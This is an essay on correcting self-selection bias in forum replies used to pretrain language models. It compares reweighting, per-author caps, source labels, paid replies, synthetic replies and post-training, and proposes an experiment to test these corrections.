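A corpus could be corrected to represent everyone who reads a post. The case for this is strongest when someone uses a model to find out what other people think. A researcher simulating a survey with a pretrained model needs it to reflect undecided people as well as those with strong views, and so does a user asking whether most people would mind a neighbour's noisy barbecue. Representing all readers also seems fairer, because people who avoid arguments online have as much claim to influence a widely used technology as people who start them.

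But someone whose kitchen is flooding would rather hear from people who know how to stop the leak than from typical readers. If knowledgeable people are keener to reply, self-selection already helps, and a developer who undid it would lose that benefit. There is some evidence that users value knowledge above resemblance to themselves. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from around the world to rate the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. People disagreed much more about the importance of value alignment, which averaged 54. However, matching a corpus to knowledgeable people is difficult because it rarely shows which repliers are knowledgeable, and many questions, such as whether to forgive a friend, have no experts.

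Developers could also decide that an assistant needn't represent any group of people, and choose a character for it, as Minder and colleagues did with synthetic comments. On this view, a corpus should include writing by rude and ignorant people because a model has to understand them, but their exact proportions don't matter much. This is probably closest to what developers do now. But developers can't specify how an assistant should behave in every situation, and the proportions in the corpus may still matter where they leave gaps. This approach also leaves a company to decide whom, if anyone, the assistant resembles.

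I think the best target depends on the use.

 Simulating a survey calls for all the readers, and fixing a leak calls for the knowledgeable ones.

### What full correction would cost

These targets conflict in the example of the 1,000 readers, most of whom don't know the answer. The last row of the table restores the readers' share of "I don't know" but keeps the thread's balance of right and wrong answers.

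| Target | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct, among those who answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The thread as it is | 55% | 41% | 3% | 57% |
| All readers | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| Readers who know | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Readers' doubt, repliers' answers | 23% | 17% | 60% | 57% |

A fully corrected thread would show how many readers don't know the answer, but a model trained on it would be less accurate. Suppose a model gives each reply as often as it appears in the training text. It gains one point for a correct answer, loses L points for a wrong one and scores nothing for "I don't know". It averages 0.55 − 0.41L points if trained on the original thread and 0.10 − 0.30L if trained on the fully corrected one. Full correction therefore gives the better score only if L is greater than about 4.

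Restoring only the doubt scores higher than full correction whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, and higher than the original thread if that penalty is more than about 1.3 points. Developers can therefore choose a different target for each feature of the replies. But whether readers know an answer is only a rough guide to when a model should say it doesn't know.

### Weighting the replies

Inverse propensity weighting counts each reply in proportion to one divided by its reply propensity. If only one in twenty of the people with a certain answer post it, each of their replies counts twenty times, to stand in for the other nineteen. The propensity then cancels out of the selection formula:

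p(y | x) × P(R = 1 | x, y) × [1 / P(R = 1 | x, y)] = p(y | x)

| Reply | Reply propensity | Expected replies | Weight | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Wrong answer | 0.05 | 15 | 20 | 300 |
| "I don't know" | 0.002 | 1.2 | 500 | 600 |

The weighted totals match the 1,000 readers exactly, but they depend heavily on very few replies. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted replies that would give a similarly precise estimate. If w is the weight of each reply, a common approximation is

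(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (20 × 5² + 15 × 20² + 1.2 × 500²) ≈ 3.3

Weighting therefore reduces about 36 replies to the equivalent of three or four. In the roughly 30% of threads where nobody replied "I don't know", the weights cut the share of correct answers, which self-selection had raised, from 57% to 25%. They don't restore the expressions of doubt that self-selection had removed.

Combining a thousand threads like this one would give an effective sample of about 3,300 replies, which is plenty for estimating how often readers in general don't know the answer. But a model also has to learn which kinds of question readers can't answer, and the evidence for any one kind may come from a handful of replies.

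Small errors in the propensities also matter. If researchers estimated the propensity for "I don't know" at 0.004 instead of 0.002, its weight would halve and its corrected share would be 43% instead of 60%. Researchers often compromise by capping the weights. With a cap of 100, the effective sample size rises from 3.3 to about 15, but the share of "I don't know" reaches only 23%.

### Using the weights in training

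Developers can apply the weights by repeating some replies and dropping others. To keep the corpus the same size, they would include each "I don't know" about 18 times and drop more than four-fifths of the correct answers. To keep every correct answer once, they would have to include each "I don't know" 100 times.

Repeating scarce text helps only up to a point. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 small models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text. The models could benefit from seeing the scarce text up to 15 or 20 times, after which their predictions on new text of the same kind got worse. The limit was lower for larger models. Eighteen repetitions might therefore be tolerable, but 100 probably wouldn't be. *Olmo 3* reports a more cautious limit of about four to seven repetitions for any part of its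 corpus. A model that sees the same unanswered question 100 times may memorise it instead of learning when to express doubt.

The alternative is to show each reply once and multiply its effect on training by its weight:

weighted error = −Σ w log q(y | x) / Σw

where q is the probability the model gives to the reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, tested this kind of weighting on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They kept the training text the same, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, and doubled the weight of the mathematics. The score on a test of school mathematics problems rose from 27.7% to 38.6%, and the score on a test of general knowledge rose slightly too. Weighting can therefore change what a model learns without any new text. But the largest weight ratio in these comparisons was 7 to 1, whereas the ratio between "I don't know"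 and a correct answer here is 100 to 1.

Research on reweighting pretraining data has mostly had aims other than correcting for self-selection. *DataFlex* (2026) describes methods that favour text the model predicts badly or text that resembles a chosen reference set. *XDoGE* (2025) uses weights to give languages with little text a larger share of training. No published method seems to set weights according to who chose to reply. But discarding an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero, as the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) points out, so developers already reweight replies whenever they filter a corpus.

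### What weighting cannot fix

Weighting can't restore replies that nobody wrote. If a group of readers has a reply propensity of zero, their weight, which is one divided by the propensity, is undefined, and there are no replies to apply it to. Suppose some readers of the washing machine thread are repair engineers who never give free advice. No weighting of the forty replies will add what those engineers know.

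Correcting a corpus requires what statisticians call overlap, which means that any text that could appear in the target must also have some chance of appearing in the training data. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) explain this condition in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They add that researchers must also observe every relevant difference between the target and the training data, and note that writers' traits usually go unrecorded.

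This second requirement is why weighting by demographics often fails. Suppose equal numbers of men and women read the 1,000-reader thread, and in each group 10% would answer correctly, 30% would answer wrongly and 60% would say "I don't know". Men are three times as likely to reply, whatever their answer. A developer who counts each woman's reply three times restores the balance between men and women. But only about 3% of the replies in each group say "I don't know", so the share is still about 3% after weighting.

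Weighting by a trait works if the trait fully explains who replies. In the example of the confident and hesitant readers, if the forum recorded each person's confidence, weights of about 11 for confident readers and 100 for hesitant ones would lower the blunt share of replies from 74% to 50%, the share among all readers.

Lin and colleagues offer a partial correction for traits that nobody recorded. Researchers assume limits on how strongly the missing traits affect both what gets into the data and what the model has to predict, then calculate the largest error those traits could cause. In the experiments, models trained to do well in this worst case did better on the real target data than models trained with ordinary weighting. However, researchers can't determine plausible limits from the data alone.

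### Limiting how much each author contributes

Developers can reduce the influence of power users by limiting the number of replies per author, which doesn't require estimating anyone's propensity to reply. Power users write a disproportionately large share of comments. *Conversational Contextual Cues* (2016) started with 2.1 billion Reddit comments and kept only those by the 400,000 most active users, each of whom had written at least 922. About 550 million comments remained after further exclusions, so these users wrote at least a quarter of the total. *Examination and Extension of Strategies for Improving Personalized Language Modeling via Interpolation* (2020) found that half of Reddit users posted 20 or fewer comments a year.

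A limit on each person's influence can be strict or gentle. Suppose one person has written 900 comments and another nine. Without a limit, the first has 100 times as much influence on training. A maximum of 100 comments each cuts the ratio to about 11 to 1. Weighting each comment by one divided by its author's total makes the two people equal.

Researchers have used similar limits for other purposes. *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users* (2019) kept only Reddit users with between 100 and 500 comments in its dataset for identifying authors. The upper limit was meant to reduce the effect of bots and unusual users, but the lower limit removed the quieter people whom a correction would try to include.

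A per-author limit also discards useful text, since the most active person on a plumbing forum may be a retired plumber who answers everyone's questions. Nor can the limit make up for the absence of people who never post. No published study seems to have measured how such a limit changes a model's dispositions.

### Labelling who is speaking

Developers can label each text with its source or speaker instead of changing the proportions. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, a model has to infer the source from the preceding words, and a few Reddit-like sentences could push it into a "Reddit mode".

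Labelling replies by group could help with self-selection by separating how a group writes from how often it appears. A model trained on labelled replies from confident and hesitant people could learn how blunt each group is. Developers could then ask the model to write like either group, or for an equal mix, without weighting the corpus.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on realistic web text. The researchers put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters learned as much from 160 billion tokens as an ordinary model did from 240 billion. The labels also gave some control over behaviour. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's text less toxic.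 On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

At least one released model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), was trained on text labelled by type, language, subject and source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that labelling text with its web address made pretraining more efficient, while labels for quality or topic had no noticeable effect on efficiency. Those labels might still help to steer a model.

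Labels can't make up for people missing from the corpus either. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained matched models on news articles with and without labels for the website, country and continent, then asked them questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. When both kinds of model received the location in the prompt, the one trained with labels was slightly better at changing its answer to suit the location. At 3 billion parameters, it did so for 24.1% of the pairs of questions, compared with 21.4% for the model trained without labels. But when they left out a continent's articles, predictions for that continent got worse whether or not the model had labels. Labeling lurkers would fail in the same way, because there would be no text to label.

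Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial languages with known grammars and tested them without labels. A model trained without labels completed sentences grammatically 81% of the time when given the first five symbols, while the model trained with the most detailed labels never did. With 25 symbols, the two performed about equally well. The labelled model had apparently learned to rely on labels instead of working out the grammar from a short prompt. A model trained on labelled forum replies might have similar trouble with a user's short question.

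Another danger is that a model may rely on a label more than on the text. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained models on multiple-choice questions in which a high "reward" score always marked the correct option. When they moved the score to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. The result was nearly the same when the score had a nonsense name. In a separate test on science questions, a model trained with a score that marked the correct option only half the time followed it to a wrong answer in 5% of cases. These experiments used later training rather than pretraining, but they suggest a risk in labelling replies as "expert". If experts are nearly always right in the corpus, a model might rely on the label even when a reply is wrong.

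### Paying people to reply

The most direct remedy is to pay a representative sample of readers to write the missing replies. The PRISM project shows what this might involve, although Kirk and colleagues collected ratings of language models, not forum replies. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the responses. The researchers recruited samples for Britain and the United States that matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity.

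Even this careful recruitment left gaps. The participants all spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The British and American samples also differed somewhat from recent census figures. Everyone came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, so people who would never sign up for such a site were missing. Participants also chose what to talk about, so they could avoid subjects they had nothing to say about.

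Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 in total. At that rate, a forum reply that takes two minutes to read and write would cost 30p, and a million replies would cost £300,000. At 50 tokens each, they would amount to 50 million tokens, less than a thousandth of one percent of the nearly 6 trillion in Olmo 3's main training mix.

Paid replies are too scarce to rebalance a whole corpus directly, but they may be more useful for measurement. Researchers could pay a few thousand readers of new threads to write the replies they would otherwise have kept to themselves, compare these with the volunteers' replies, estimate how likely different readers are to reply, and use those estimates to weight the replies in similar threads. The results would still depend on payment not changing what people say, and the researchers would have to stop participants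 from using chatbots to write the replies.

### Writing the missing replies artificially

A language model could write replies on behalf of the silent readers much more cheaply. In the 1,000-reader example, adding about 51 "I don't know" replies to each thread would raise the share of such replies to 60% without giving any reply an enormous weight or changing the balance of right and wrong answers. Developers would have to exempt these replies from their usual filters. *Dolma* (2024), for instance, removed Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters, which would exclude nearly all of them.

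Experiments have shown that adding synthetic documents about AI to training data can change a model's behaviour. But the model that writes synthetic replies has itself learned mainly from people who post, so the lurkers it writes may be stereotypes, or may sound like frequent commenters who apologise more. It also can't establish that 60% is the right share. That figure has to come from real readers, so synthetic replies can extend a good estimate but can't replace one.

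Synthetic replies are safer when developers want a particular behaviour than when they want to represent the public. For example, a developer who wants a model to admit ignorance can generate replies that do so for questions the model can't answer, without knowing what any forum reader would have said.

### Leaving it to post-training

Developers may reasonably leave the corpus alone and correct the assistant afterwards. Post-training costs much less than pretraining, developers do it anyway, and it can nearly eliminate a habit they know about. This approach suits the view that developers should choose the assistant's character. It is less suitable for simulating the public, since post-training tends to make forum simulations too polite. It may also miss habits that appear only in situations the training doesn't cover.

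Post-training can also introduce new selection bias. Frauen and colleagues note that some responses are more likely than others to reach raters. If raters can skip questions they find difficult, the ratings may again come mostly from confident people.

### How to test a correction

An inexpensive experiment could test whether weighting works when the propensities are known. Researchers would take conversations in which everybody had to answer, then delete replies at random with probabilities that depend on their content. They would train one small model on the complete conversations, another on the remaining replies and a third on the remaining replies with the correct weights. If the third model didn't behave like the first, weighting would probably also fail on a real forum, where researchers have to estimate the propensities.

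The full experiment needs to include people who would normally read a thread without replying. Suppose researchers post 25,000 questions on forums that agree to take part. For each question, they collect 40 replies from people who chose to post. They also pick 40 readers at random from everyone who opened the page and pay them to write what they would have said, before they see anyone else's reply. This produces a million replies of each kind, which the researchers use to build four versions of the threads.

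| Version | Replies to each question | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 40 from volunteers | The usual skew |
| Corrected | 40 from randomly chosen readers | Removing self-selection |
| Weighted | The volunteers' 40, with estimated weights | Whether weights can replace the missing replies |
| Labelled | 20 of each kind, marked "volunteered" or "asked" | Whether one model can learn both |

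Everything else should be the same for each model, including its size, the order of the other training text and the number of times each thread appears. This last condition is easy to overlook. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, used short training runs to predict the best mixture of web pages and Wikipedia articles for a run 16 times as long. For their largest model, the predicted share of web pages was wrong by 85 percentage points when the short run repeated the Wikipedia articles less often than the long run did. When they matched the repetition, the error fell to 10 points.

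Results from Sedova and colleagues suggest a practical scale for the experiment. With 50 million tokens of scarce text, about the amount in a million short replies, their 539-million-parameter model did best when that text was repeated roughly 20 times, making up 1.9% of its training. Researchers running the new experiment should remove other forum pages from the remaining 98%, since these would bring the usual skew into every model. They should also train several copies of each version from different random starting points to see how much the results vary by chance.

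The researchers would then choose a few dispositions in advance, such as admitting ignorance, giving a blunt verdict and agreeing with a hostile remark. Each pretrained model would answer questions it had not seen in training, and judges who didn't know which model wrote each answer would count how often each behaviour appeared. The researchers would also record how many of the attempted answers were correct, because a correction that made a model express more doubt but answer less accurately might not be worthwhile. Finally, all the models would go through identical post-training and take the same tests again, plus others set in situations unlike the post-training examples.

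Suppose that before post-training, a model trained on the original corpus says "I don't know" to 5% of questions and a model trained on the corrected corpus says it to 45%. If the figures after post-training were 20% and 24%, post-training would have removed nine-tenths of the difference, and there would be little reason to correct the corpus when building an assistant.

Paying readers to reply could change what they write, so their replies might differ from volunteers' for reasons other than self-selection. To check, the researchers should ask each paid reader whether they would have replied unpaid and unasked, and compare the replies of those who say yes with the volunteers'. If the two sets differ, the money or the request has probably changed what people write, although some people may also have misjudged what they would have done.

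The weighted model matters most for old threads. If it behaved like the corrected model, developers could try similar weights on old threads where self-selection seems to work the same way. If it behaved like the original model, or memorised the few replies with large weights, developers would need new replies from people who usually say nothing.
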